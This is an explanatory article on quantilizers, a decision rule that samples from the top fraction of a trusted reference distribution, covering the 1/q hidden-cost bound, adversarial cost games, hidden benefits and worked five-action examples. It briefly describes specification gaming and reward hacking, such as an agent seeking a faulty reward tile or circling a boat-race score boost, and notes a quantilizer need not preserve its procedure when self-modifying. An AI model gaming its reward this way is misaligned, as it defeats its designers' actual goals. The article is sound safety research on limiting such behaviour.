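# Choosing the reference distribution and penalty function in a quantilizer

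## What a quantilizer does with its reference distribution

A quantilizer is a decision rule for an AI system whose designers know that its objective is imperfect. It ranks the available actions by that objective, then draws one at random from the top fraction of a probability distribution the designers already trust, such as the actions a human in the same position would tend to take, rather than always taking the top-ranked one. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the rule in 2015, and her paper followed at an AAAI-16 workshop. *Quantilization*, an index page on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as a theoretical tool more than a design that anyone could build.

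The imperfect objective is called the *proxy*, U. It stands in for the *true utility*, U*, which is what the designers want but nobody has fully written down. The trusted distribution is the *reference distribution*, γ (gamma), which many authors call the "base distribution". The rule draws from a fraction q of γ, where 0 < q ≤ 1.

### Why maximizing a proxy goes wrong

Designers use proxies because what they want is hard to state or measure. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a typical case. The company wanted its language models to be helpful and factually accurate, which only a person who checks the answers carefully can judge. So it trained a second model to predict human preferences and used the predictions as an objective. This works up to a point, but the article warns against optimizing the objective too much.

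The warning goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once it is used for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished several mechanisms covered by this slogan, two of which matter here. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, illustrates the milder one with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The players will turn out somewhat worse than their height suggested, because height and ability correlate imperfectly, but without other information, tall players are still the better choice.

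*Extremal Goodhart* is worse. The proxy and the true goal agree well enough over the ordinary range of options, but strong optimization pushes the choice outside that range, where they no longer agree. Weak optimization may not reveal the problem because it stays within the ordinary range.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reports a small experiment in which an agent moves around a grid of 25 tiles. The goal tiles give a reward of 0.9, which is their true value, the empty tiles give 0.1, and one faulty tile gives 1 but is worth nothing. A reward maximizer therefore seeks the one tile whose reward is wrong. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, two standard learning algorithms could not overcome the false reward, and a quantilizing agent did better. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes less contrived cases.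 In one, a system learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly through one score boost without finishing the race. In another, simulated creatures selected for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

A quantilizer's designers need a distribution over actions on which they believe the proxy's error is small *on average*, but they don't need to estimate the error at any particular action. This is a weaker requirement than modeling the proxy's errors and correcting for them. In principle, a good enough probability distribution over the possible errors would make that correction work, but the correction would have to hold for proposals that an optimizer selected precisely because they look good under that distribution. *Embedded Agency* doubts that any prior deserves that much trust, and human judgment certainly wouldn't deserve it under the same pressure.

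### Satisficing, with the slack removed

MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's article, presents quantilization as a formal version of *satisficing*, or settling for an action whose expected utility clears a threshold. Satisficing is appealing because a system that looks for a good strategy rather than the best one seems less likely to end up with an extraordinary one.

A satisficer's threshold leaves open which of the acceptable actions the system takes. The maximizing action always clears the threshold if anything does, so a satisficer could pick it every time without breaking a rule. It could also meet the threshold by building a maximizer and handing over the job. A quantilizer instead fixes the probability of every action. MIRI argues that building a maximizer is not in general an effective way to quantilize, and that a quantilizer will avoid doing so if such a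 step is bizarre under the reference distribution γ.

The reply to the delegation worry is reasonable for a single choice from a γ in which delegation is rare. It is much less convincing for a system that goes on to modify itself. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve the quantilizing procedure when it improves itself or builds other agents.

### The procedure

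For a finite list of actions the rule works as follows.

1. Take the reference distribution γ, which gives each action a probability.
2. Score every action with the proxy U and sort the list from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Go down the list, adding up the γ-probabilities, until the running total reaches q.
4. Call the action at which this happens the boundary action. Usually only part of its probability fits under q. Keep that part, and discard the rest of it along with every action further down.
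5. Divide all the remaining probabilities by q, so that they sum to 1 again, and draw one action at random.

In symbols, with Q for the resulting distribution:

- Q(a) = γ(a)/q for every action a ranked above the boundary;
- Q(b) = 1 − Σ γ(a)/q for the boundary action b, where the sum runs over the actions ranked above it;
- Q(a) = 0 for every action ranked below the boundary.

A quantilizer needs a convention for ties only when they fall on the boundary. Carey, following Taylor, puts tied actions in an arbitrary order, so one of them may receive the whole leftover share. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits the share among the tied actions in proportion to their probability under γ. Both conventions give the same expected proxy score.

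Once q is fixed, the proxy affects the outcome only through how it ranks the actions, so the size of the gap between the best and second-best actions makes no difference. The rule never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. This guarantees that the expected harm left out of the proxy is at most 1/q times what it would be if the system sampled from γ.

### Five actions

Suppose a system can take one of five actions, A to E. The first two rows of the table give the actions' proxy scores and their probabilities under the reference distribution. The other rows show how quantilizers with smaller and smaller q choose among the actions.

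| | A | B | C | D | E | Expected proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score U | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 100 | |
| Reference γ (q = 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 1.895 |
| q = 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 2.79 |
| q = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 4.95 |
| q = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 14.5 |
| q = 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

When q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the 0.1 of probability with the highest proxy scores. E contributes 0.001 and D contributes 0.049, for a total of 0.05. The other 0.05 comes from C, the boundary action, and is a third of C's probability of 0.15. Dividing by 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.01 for E, 0.49 for D and 0.50 for C. The expected proxy score is 0.01 × 100 + 0.49 × 5 + 0.50 × 3 = 4.95, compared with 1.895 for the reference distribution.

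The two ends of the table are the limiting cases. At q = 1, no actions are cut, so the quantilizer reproduces γ exactly. If γ describes human behaviour, the quantilizer simply imitates humans. As q approaches 0, the quantilizer converges on the best-scoring action in the *support* of γ, the set of actions to which γ gives more than zero probability. With a finite list of actions, it gets there before q reaches 0. Here, it always chooses E once q is 0.001 or less, because E alone then makes up the top q of γ's probability.

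MIRI's announcement describes a hypothetical system that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. E could be a trade that causes a crash or a brilliant idea that people rarely have, and either could score 100. A maximizer always takes E. The 0.1-quantilizer takes it once in a hundred decisions, ten times its rate in the reference distribution, and gets most of its improvement from other actions. If E were actually worth 0 instead of 100, the quantilizer would still average 3.95, more than double the reference distribution's 1.795.

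A real system could hardly list all its possible actions, but it could approximate the rule by sampling. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* describes how one would do this now. One would train a policy that seems safe, such as a language model or an imitator of humans, draw many samples from it, score them to estimate the cutoff, and then keep sampling until an output beats the cutoff. A simpler method is to draw N samples and take the best one. In the five-action case, taking the best of 10 samples selects E with probability 0.00996, almost exactly the quantilizer's 0.01, and has an expected proxy score of about 4.64. This score is lower than the quantilizer's because occasionally a batch of ten contains nothing better than B.

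### The same proxy with a different γ

The next examples keep the proxy and q = 0.1 and change only the reference distribution. In the first, E has probability 0, D has 0.05, and the other probabilities are unchanged. The 0.1-quantilizer then picks C and D with probability 0.50 each, for an expected proxy score of 4. No value of q would make it pick E, and a low enough q would make it always pick D.

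If γ is instead uniform, with 0.20 on each action, E alone more than fills the top tenth, so the 0.1-quantilizer always picks E, as a maximizer would. Across the three reference distributions, the chance of E goes from 0 to 0.01 to 1, even though q stays the same. We therefore can't tell much about how cautious a quantilizer is from q without also knowing γ.

MIRI's announcement gives the example of a system told to reduce cancer rates, which could do so by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness, so that fewer people live to develop cancer. If γ gives this plan very little probability, the quantilizer is unlikely to choose it even if it scores highly on the proxy. But a γ that gives no probability to bad plans that nobody would think of may also give none to good plans that nobody would think of, and then the quantilizer cannot find those either.

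So a designer first has to choose γ. This is difficult, as *Embedded Agency* points out by asking where "trusted" distributions come from. Human behaviour is the usual suggestion, but it has its own problems.

The designer also has to decide which hidden costs to guard against. In the five-action example, suppose E has a true utility of −1,000 and the proxy is right about everything else. The reference distribution, which takes E once in a thousand decisions, has an expected true utility of 0.795, while the 0.1-quantilizer has −6.05. The quantilizer is now clearly the worse choice, although it was clearly better when E was merely worthless and γ, U and q have not changed.

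The standard quantilizer keeps E, even though its score is far out of line with the others. In a reply to the LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a commenter explains that quantilizing maximizes a guaranteed lower bound on true utility, given an assumption about how closely the proxy tracks true utility in some region. If the designers, who cannot see the proxy's errors, instead assume that the approximation gets worse faster, cutting off the top can be better than sampling from the whole top fraction.

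## Why an unknown cost leads to a cap on probability ratios

Taylor's way of choosing which hidden costs to guard against was to assume very little about them. Write C(a) for the *hidden cost* of action a, the harm it does that the proxy leaves out. The designers don't know C. They assume only that it is never negative and that its average under the reference distribution is at most 1:

Σ γ(a)C(a) ≤ 1.

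The number 1 sets the unit of measurement. The assumption doesn't restrict which actions have a cost, and it allows a rare action to have a very large one. In the five-action example, a cost of 1,000 on E and 0 on every other action satisfies it, because γ(E) is 0.001. So does a cost of 2 on A alone, or a cost of 1 on every action.

### The 1/q guarantee

Under this assumption, a q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q. The proof has two steps.

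The first step is to show that Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a, where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. This is immediate except at the boundary action b, where Q(b) = 1 − Σ γ(a)/q, summed over the actions above b. Together, b and the actions above it have a total probability of at least q under γ. Dividing by q and rearranging gives Q(b) ≤ γ(b)/q. Carey states this step as a separate lemma.

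The second step is to multiply each inequality by C(a) and add them up:

Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)C(a) ≤ 1/q.

The multiplication preserves the inequality only because C(a) is never negative, so the argument would fail if some actions had hidden benefits.

MIRI gives the example of a 0.01-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 100 times that of sampling from γ. The same argument bounds the chance of a disaster. If the disastrous actions have a total probability of one in a million under γ, a 0.1-quantilizer takes one of them with probability at most one in 100,000.

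The proof doesn't use the proxy U, so the bound holds even if U is badly wrong. It also holds for any other rule that respects the same cap on probabilities, such as taking the best of N samples from γ. An action a can be chosen only if it appears among the samples, which happens with probability at most Nγ(a). Taking the best of 10 samples therefore has the same cost bound as a 0.1-quantilizer.

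### The worst case for any policy

Any rule that gives this guarantee must respect the cap. To see why, let S be any policy, meaning any probability distribution over the actions, and suppose an adversary who knows S chooses C to make S perform as badly as possible. The adversary's only constraint is that the average cost under γ must be at most 1.

Putting the entire cost on one action a allows C(a) = 1/γ(a), since the average under γ is then exactly 1. The policy takes this action with probability S(a), so its expected cost is S(a)/γ(a). This is the *probability ratio*, or how many times likelier the action is under the policy than under the reference distribution. The adversary does best by picking the action with the largest ratio. Spreading the cost over several actions would only produce an average of their ratios, which can't be larger. So

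worst-case expected cost of S = the largest value of S(a)/γ(a).

A policy's expected cost is therefore guaranteed to be at most 1/q, whatever C turns out to be, if and only if S(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. The cap on probability ratios follows from the assumption about costs, so the designers do not need to add it as a separate safety rule.

If S gives any probability to an action outside the support of γ, the worst-case cost of S is unbounded, because that action contributes nothing to the average under γ and the adversary can make it as costly as they like. Copying γ exactly has a worst-case cost of 1. This is the lowest possible, because each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so any other policy must take some action more often than γ does.

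Under the uniform reference distribution, the 0.1-quantilizer always picks E, yet its guarantee still holds. E's probability rises from 0.20 to 1, so the worst-case cost is only 5 if the average cost under the uniform distribution is at most 1. But if E really costs 1,000, that average is 200 and the assumption is false. The theorem still applies if the designers change γ, but they need to check the assumption about costs again.

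### Why quantilizing is the best use of the cap

Many policies, including copying γ, satisfy a cap of 1/q. Of these, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score.

Each action a can have a probability of at most γ(a)/q. The quantilizer maximizes expected score under this cap by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

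For a proof, let S be any policy that respects the cap and let b be the quantilizer's boundary action. Since Q and S both sum to 1, subtracting the constant U(b) from every score leaves the difference between their expected scores unchanged:

Σ Q(a)U(a) − Σ S(a)U(a) = Σ [Q(a) − S(a)] × [U(a) − U(b)].

- For an action ranked above b, Q(a) is at the cap, so the first bracket is at least 0, and so is the second.
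- For b itself, the second bracket is 0.
- For an action ranked below b, Q(a) is 0, so neither bracket is positive, and their product is at least 0.

Every term in the sum is at least 0, so S can't have a higher expected score than Q.

Carey, who reproduces Taylor's theorems with proofs, uses this to compare an arbitrary policy with a quantilizer. If q is 1 divided by the policy's largest probability ratio, the q-quantilizer has at least as high an expected proxy score and no higher a worst-case cost. For example, always choosing D gives a proxy score of 5 and a worst-case cost of 1/0.049, or about 20.4. A 0.05-quantilizer, which chooses D with probability 0.98 and E with probability 0.02, gives an expected proxy score of 6.9 and a worst-case cost of 20. The same result explains why taking the best of 10 samples could not beat the 0.1-quantilizer's expected score.

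The result depends on the designers knowing nothing else about C. If they knew that only E could have a hidden cost, they could always choose D and get a proxy score of 5 with no hidden cost.

### A cost ceiling or a price on cost

So far q has been given. There are two natural ways to turn the choice of q into an optimization problem.

The first is to set a ceiling, C_max, on the expected hidden cost and maximize the expected proxy score among policies that do not exceed it for any allowed C. By the previous results, these are the policies whose largest probability ratio is at most C_max, and the best of them is a quantilizer with q = 1/C_max. The ceiling has to be at least 1, because even copying γ can have an expected cost of 1.

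The second is to put a price on hidden cost. Let η (eta) be the number of units of proxy score that one unit of C is worth. As C averages at most 1 under γ, η is also the assumed average size of the hidden cost, measured in the proxy's units. The system chooses S to maximize the expected value of U − ηC, knowing that the adversary will choose the C that makes this value as low as possible. This is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Once the adversary has chosen the worst C, the system's *guaranteed value* is

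(expected U under S) − η × (largest probability ratio of S).

The next table shows what quantilizers achieve in the five-action example if E costs 1,000 and the other four actions cost nothing. This cost function is a worst case for each row, because no action has a higher probability ratio than E.

| q | Expected proxy | Expected cost | Guaranteed value, η = 0.1 | Guaranteed value, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
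| 1 (imitation) | 1.895 | 1 | 1.795 | 0.895 |
| 0.5 | 2.79 | 2 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 3.975 | 5 | 3.475 | −1.025 |
| 0.1 | 4.95 | 10 | 3.95 | −5.05 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 20 | 4.9 | −13.1 |
| 0.01 | 14.5 | 100 | 4.5 | −85.5 |
| 0.001 (maximizer) | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | −900 |

The solutions to both problems come from the same list of quantilizers, which can be plotted as a curve showing the highest achievable proxy score at each worst-case cost. With a ceiling on cost, the solution is the point on the curve where the cost equals the ceiling. If each unit of cost instead carries a penalty of η, the solution is the point where the curve's slope falls to η, because beyond it an extra unit of cost adds less than η units of proxy score.

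This works because the curve flattens as it rises. Raising the cap lets the system move probability from the boundary action to the actions above it. As the cap rises, the boundary action moves up the ranking, so each further shift takes probability from a better action and gains less.

The match between the two problems is exact except for ties. With a finite list of actions, the curve consists of straight segments joined at corners. Each corner is optimal for a range of prices, while a price equal to the slope of a segment makes every point on that segment equally good. In the example, the corners are at q = 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.001. The 0.1-quantilizer lies between two corners, so it solves the pricing problem only when η = 0.195, and then it ties with every other q between 0.05 and 0.2.

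### How η fixes q

The slope of the curve has a simple formula. If the boundary action has score u, raising the cap by one unit adds γ(a) to the probability of each action a above the boundary and takes the same total away from the boundary action. The expected score therefore rises by

Σ γ(a) max(U(a) − u, 0),

which is the average amount, under γ, by which the proxy exceeds u, with lower scores counting as 0. Call this the *average excess* over u.

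To find the best q for a given η, start with u at the highest score, where the average excess is 0. Lower u until the average excess equals η. Then set q to the total γ-probability of the actions that score above u. (If u lands exactly on an action's score, including any part of that action's probability in q gives the same guaranteed value.)

For the five actions, the average excess is 0.095 at u = 5 and 0.195 at u = 3, so an η of 0.1 puts u between 3 and 5. Solving 0.001(100 − u) + 0.049(5 − u) = 0.1 gives u = 4.9. Only D and E score above 4.9, and their combined probability is 0.05, so the best q is 0.05. The other cases work the same way.

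| η | Actions above u | Best q |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.095 | E | 0.001 |
| 0.095 to 0.195 | D, E | 0.05 |
| 0.195 to 0.395 | C, D, E | 0.2 |
| 0.395 to 0.895 | B, C, D, E | 0.5 |
| above 0.895 | all five | 1 |

The guaranteed value of 4.9 in the earlier table equals the threshold u. For a quantilizer that keeps exactly the actions above u, the expected proxy score is u plus the average excess divided by q, and the worst-case penalty is η/q. When the average excess equals η, these two terms cancel, so the guaranteed value is u.

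Analyzing the game from the adversary's side gives the same number. To stop the system from getting more than u, the adversary has to bring every higher-scoring action down to u, which takes a cost of (U(a) − u)/η on each. This is possible as long as the average excess over u is at most η. In the example, the adversary puts a cost of 951 on E and 1 on D. After the penalty, both actions are worth 4.9, and the other three are worth less.

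So the quantilizer can guarantee 4.9, and the adversary can hold any policy to at most 4.9. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The system still needs to randomize, even though D and E are equally good against this C. If it always chose D, the adversary could put the entire cost on D and cut the guaranteed value to about 2.96.

When η is 1, u must fall to 0.895, which is below the score of every action. The quantilizer then keeps all of γ, so it imitates. In general, imitation is best whenever η is at least the gap between γ's average proxy score and the lowest score in its support. If the proxy is nearly flat over ordinary actions, there is little reason to depart from them.

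At the other end, always taking the top action is best only if η is below the product of that action's probability under γ and its lead over the second-best action, which here is 0.001 × 95 = 0.095. If γ is spread over a continuous range, so that no single action has positive probability, and the average proxy score is finite, then any η above 0 leads to a q above 0. Pure maximization is then best only if the designers assume that there is no hidden cost.

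If the system can also do nothing, with a known value of 0, it should act only if the guaranteed value of acting is positive. In the example, if η were 2, even imitation would guarantee only −0.105, so the system should do nothing.

### What happens if η is wrong

One natural way to define η is as the average amount by which the proxy overestimates true utility under γ, counting underestimates as zero. If C is the overestimate divided by η, then U − ηC is never higher than the true utility U*, so the guaranteed value is a lower bound on expected true utility. Carey writes k for η and states the same bound, that the expected true utility of a q-quantilizer is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q.

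This explains why the 0.1-quantilizer did better than the reference distribution when E was worthless but worse when E was worth −1,000. In the first case the proxy overestimates E by 100, so η is 0.1, and the best choice is q = 0.05. In the second it overestimates E by 1,100, so η is 1.1, and the best choice is to imitate the reference distribution. But designers who can't see the proxy's errors can't calculate η this way. If η is higher than they assumed, the guaranteed value falls by the difference divided by q. For example, a 0.05-quantilizer chosen for η = 0.1 has a guaranteed value of 4.9, but if η is really 1.1, the guaranteed value is −15.1.

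Whether the designers fix q or η in advance also matters, even though the two problems have the same solutions. With q fixed, raising the proxy score of E from 100 to 200 does not change what the quantilizer does. With η fixed at 0.1, the same change raises the average excess over 5 from 0.095 to 0.195, and the best q falls from 0.05 to 0.001, so the system now always takes E.

This is the right decision if the assumption is true. If the average hidden cost is 0.1, E can have at most 100 units of hidden harm, so with a score of 200 it is still worth at least 100. But if E is worthless and the higher score is just a bigger error, then η is really 0.2, and recalculating with that value would have kept q at 0.05. Fixing η is therefore risky when the proxy can produce extreme scores that the designers didn't anticipate. A fixed q may be too low or too high, but an inflated score cannot change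 it.

### Playing the game in practice

A system that can quantilize by sampling from γ doesn't need to construct the adversary. But it needs roughly 1/q draws for each acceptable action, so a q of one in a million is impractical if scoring each action takes a lot of computation. The system then has to search for good actions instead of relying on random draws from γ.

One option is to restrict C to cost functions that a model can learn, and train that model as the adversary alongside the policy. This weakens the guarantee, because the policy could still do harm under a cost function too complicated for the model to learn. Another option is to train a second system to bet on whether an action came from the policy or from γ. When an action is much more likely under the policy than under γ, betting on the policy is a good bet, so penalizing the policy for the bettor's winnings would discourage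 large probability ratios without learning C.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a related method for systems that act over many steps. Its algorithm repeatedly estimates how often the current policy visits different situations, constructs the worst-case reward from that estimate, and updates the policy against that reward. The theoretical guarantee concerns *first-order stationarity*, roughly the point where small adjustments to the policy no longer help. This is weaker than the result for a finite list of actions, where the quantilizer is the best of all possible policies.

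### Why a bonus for common actions isn't enough

There is a simpler-looking way to combine a proxy with a reference distribution. Give each action a bonus for being common and take the single action with the highest total:

U(a) + λ log γ(a), with λ > 0.

The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so rare actions lose points, and λ sets how many.

In the five-action example, this rule always chooses E, the rarest action, when λ is below about 15.9, and always chooses A, the most common action, when λ is above that. With λ = 10, for instance, E scores 100 − 69.1 = 30.9 and A scores 1 − 6.9 = −5.9. No value of λ makes the rule choose B, C or D. Neither E nor A is a good choice, because always taking E has a worst-case cost of 1,000, and always taking A has the same worst-case cost as a 0.5-quantilizer (2) but a lower proxy score (1 instead of 2.79).

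The underlying problem is that the rule puts all its probability on one action. Its worst-case cost is 1/γ(a) for whichever action it picks, so the cost depends on how finely the designers divide up the options. Suppose A is sending a routine message, which the system could word in 1,000 equally likely ways, each with a probability of 0.0005 under γ. If the rule picks one wording, its worst-case cost is 2,000 instead of 2, although it is still sending the same routine message. The finer division can also change the decision. With λ = 16, the rule would choose A as a single action, but each separate wording scores about −121, against −10.5 for E, so it chooses E. A quantilizer's chance of choosing E stays the same, because dividing A into equally scored wordings doesn't change how much of γ lies above any threshold.

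In the limit of a continuous range of actions, every action has probability 0 under γ, and the worst-case cost of choosing one has no upper bound. Carey concludes this about all algorithms that choose one action by a weighted sum of optimization and imitation. He describes the published methods for combining reinforcement learning with demonstrations as variations on such a sum. One adds an initial phase of pure imitation, and another ignores demonstrations that look worse than what the system expects to achieve alone. Carey notes that the designers of these methods did not intend them to handle errors in the reward.

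Some methods that reward staying close to γ avoid this objection. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole policy departs from γ, also favours spreading probability over many actions, so the resulting policy stays random. But it limits a different kind of departure from γ, so it protects against a different class of hidden costs.

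## What it means for the proxy to be well-behaved on the reference distribution

The guarantees so far rest on one assumption, that the average hidden cost under γ is small. People often describe this by calling the proxy "well-behaved" on the reference distribution. The assumption is only about an average, so it doesn't require the proxy to be roughly right about every action a human might take.

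### A small average can hide a large error

When E is worthless, the proxy overestimates it by 100, but the average overestimate is only 0.1. If E were ten times rarer, the proxy could overestimate it by 1,000 and the average would be the same.

A limit on the proxy's error at every action would be a much stronger assumption, and it would make the quantilizer unnecessary. If the designers knew that the proxy never overestimates an action by more than δ, they could take the highest-scoring action, and its true utility would be at most δ below its score.

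The designers could check the average by drawing some actions from γ, asking people to judge what each is really worth, and comparing the answers with the proxy, but they could easily miss a rare action with a very large cost. If E is the only action that the proxy gets wrong, a sample of 100 actions contains no E about 90% of the time, and the proxy then looks perfect. Even a sample of 1,000 misses E 37% of the time. Since a rare action can have a cost of any size, no finite sample can put an upper bound on the average cost by itself. The designers also need some reason to believe that disasters are rare under γ, or that their size is limited.

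### Mistakes that a teacher seldom makes

Carey offers such a reason by treating γ as a set of demonstrations from a teacher. He writes true utility as U* = U + I, where I is the *implicit reward*, meaning everything the designers care about but left out of the objective. The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if

Σ γ(a)I(a) ≥ −k.

Under this assumption, a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then show it by example. Suppose a driving instructor's written objective rewards only short journey times. Leaving out "don't drive on the pavement" does little harm if the instructor almost never drives there, but omitting "don't speed" is a problem if the instructor speeds on most trips.

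This looks like the earlier assumption with k in place of η, but the value of I can be positive as well as negative. An action that is better than the proxy indicates counts as zero when η is the average overestimate, whereas in the k-adequacy condition it can offset harm from other actions.

### Why hidden benefits matter

How much this changes depends on what else the designers know about I, and Carey proves results for three cases, where c ≥ 0.

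| What the designers know about I | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| No action hides a benefit above c | A quantilizer | Expected U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| No action hides a loss above c | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | The larger of (highest U − c) and (average U under γ − k) |
| Nothing beyond k-adequacy | Imitation | Average U under γ − k |

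The limited-benefits case reduces to the one in the previous section. The quantity c − I(a) is never negative, so it can serve as the hidden cost, and its average under γ is at most k + c. Under a quantilizer, its average is at most (k + c)/q. Subtracting c from this bound gives the formula in the table, and setting c = 0 recovers the standard guarantee.

Even a small c makes a large difference. With k = 0.1 and no hidden benefits, the best choice in the five-action example was q = 0.05, with a guaranteed value of 4.9. If each action could hide a benefit of up to c = 1, that quantilizer's guaranteed value would fall to −14.1. The adversary could give A, B, C and D a benefit of 1 each, which would offset an increase in the loss on E from 100 to 1,099. This in effect raises k from 0.1 to 1.1, so the best choice becomes q = 1, which imitates γ.

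If no action can hide a loss above c, a maximizer is guaranteed the highest score minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed γ's average score minus k. No other policy can guarantee more than the better of these two. For example, the 0.1-quantilizer never takes A, so the adversary can put a large benefit there that the system won't collect. That benefit offsets losses in γ's average, which lets the adversary put the maximum loss on C, D and E. The quantilizer is then guaranteed only 4.95 − c, while the maximizer is guaranteed 100 − c. Maximizing is best if c is 50, but if c is 1,000 and k is 0.1, imitating is best and guarantees 1.795.

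The general proof splits any policy into a copy of γ and a remainder that leaves out at least one action. The policy's worst-case value is then at most a weighted average of the maximizer's and the imitator's guarantees. Carey's theorem as printed gives both guarantees as upper limits, but the proof supports only the larger one as a limit, because a weighted average can exceed the smaller.

Now suppose that E has a hidden loss of 1,000,000 and A has a hidden benefit of 2,000. Under γ, E contributes −1,000 to the average and A contributes +1,000, so the hidden rewards average zero and the demonstrations are k-adequate even for k = 0. Yet the 0.1-quantilizer takes E once in a hundred decisions and never takes A, so its expected hidden loss is 10,000. Doubling both hidden amounts doubles this loss and leaves the reference average at zero, so the loss can be arbitrarily large.

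Staying very close to γ doesn't solve the problem. A 0.99-quantilizer gains about 0.009 in expected proxy score and loses about 20 in hidden reward. Only an exact copy of γ avoids the problem, because any other policy takes some action more often than γ does and another less often, and the adversary can hide a harm in the first and a matching benefit in the second.

The guarantee needs a limit on each action's hidden benefits, because large benefits can offset hidden costs and make the average look good. It doesn't need a limit on hidden costs, since it already allows for enormous costs on rare actions. A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post about building quantilizers from learned models, is therefore wrong to state that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden cost has an upper limit.

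### Counting errors in both directions

The designers can restore a guarantee by refusing to let good surprises cancel bad ones. Suppose they assume that the average *absolute* error of the proxy is at most ε:

Σ γ(a)|U(a) − U*(a)| ≤ ε.

The absolute error is never negative, so the proof of the 1/q guarantee works with |U − U*| in place of C. A q-quantilizer's expected true utility is therefore at least its expected proxy score minus ε/q. This bound holds even though the assumption permits underestimates, because an adversary who made an action better than it looks would use up part of the allowed error and help the system.

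In the last example, the average absolute error is 2,000, so the guarantee for q = 0.1 limits the loss to 20,000. The actual loss is 10,000. Counting only the overestimates gives η = 1,000 and a limit of exactly 10,000. Both limits are weak for a system whose highest proxy score is 100, but with η this high, the rule for choosing q correctly selects imitation. A designer who used the net average error of zero as η would have chosen to maximize.

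To estimate ε or η, the designers have to work out the proxy's error for each action separately and then take the average. Comparing an employee's total score for a year with the total value of the work gives a net average, in which errors can cancel. Working out each error is harder because it requires judging what individual actions were worth.

### When the error grows with the score

You also can't tell from the average under γ where in the ranking the errors are. Quantilizing works best when some fairly common actions have good scores and little hidden harm, and actions with misleadingly high scores are much rarer. Even then, q must be low enough to exclude mediocre actions but high enough to include more than the misleading ones.

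In other cases the fault is in the proxy, and no value of q helps. Suppose the proxy overestimates each action's true utility by twice the action's proxy score. Expected true utility is then −1.895 under γ, −4.95 under the 0.1-quantilizer and −100 under the maximizer, so selecting harder makes the outcome worse. The average overestimate under γ is 3.79, and a designer who knew this would prefer imitation to quantilizing, and doing nothing to both.

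A different rule would sample from all actions that score within, say, 10% of the maximum, however rare they are. This avoids mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only the harmful ones. In the five-action example, it leaves only E.

The rule makes more sense if the designers cap the score and make sure there is an ordinary way to reach the cap. They might ask for one paperclip, give no credit for a second, and leave steel wire and pliers within reach. Bending the wire then gets the maximum score, as do many small variations on it, and a more unusual plan can't score higher. If the designers of the five-action system capped the score at 5, D and E would tie, and sampling between them in proportion to γ would give D 98% of the time.

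### When to cut off the top of the ranking

If very high scores are suspicious, the system could leave out the highest-scoring actions. Removing E from the 0.1-quantilizer moves its 0.01 of probability to C, the boundary action. This helps only if E's true value is less than 3, the value of C.

Whether a very high score is likely to be an error depends on how often large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the strength of Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the true goal. If the tail is long, meaning very large gaps are not especially rare, optimizing the measure can work against the goal. Designers who knew the distributions of both the error and the true utility could calculate the best percentile of the ranking and always choose an action there,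 without randomizing. But a small mistake about either distribution could change the best percentile considerably.

The standard cost assumption gives no reason to cut off the top. In the equilibrium of the previous section, the adversary lowers E's value only to the threshold u, so keeping E does not reduce the guaranteed value. To justify removing E, the designers have to assume that the proxy is less reliable on E than elsewhere.

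Let s(a) be the scale of the errors they expect at action a, and suppose they assume that

Σ γ(a)C(a)/s(a) ≤ η.

An adversary can now put a cost of up to ηs(a)/γ(a) on one action. The worst-case cost of a policy S is therefore η times the largest value of S(a)s(a)/γ(a). The factor s(a) affects the cap as if each action's reference probability had been divided by s(a), so treating the proxy as unreliable for an action has the same effect as treating the action as rarer in γ.

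Suppose η is 0.1, and s is 1 for the first four actions and 100 for E. The hidden cost of E could be as high as 10,000, and the standard 0.1-quantilizer has a guaranteed value of 4.95 − 100 = −95.05. If E were excluded, the system would choose C with probability 0.51 and D with probability 0.49. Its expected proxy score would drop to 3.98, but its guaranteed value would rise to 2.98. Taking E with probability 0.0001 would raise the guaranteed value by only another 0.0097, so cutting off the top is close to the best policy here.

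Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023) describe a project on variations of this kind in *AISC team report*. The team, including Jeremy Gillen, started from the intuition that uncertainty about goals can motivate *soft optimization*, which means limiting how hard a system pursues its objective.

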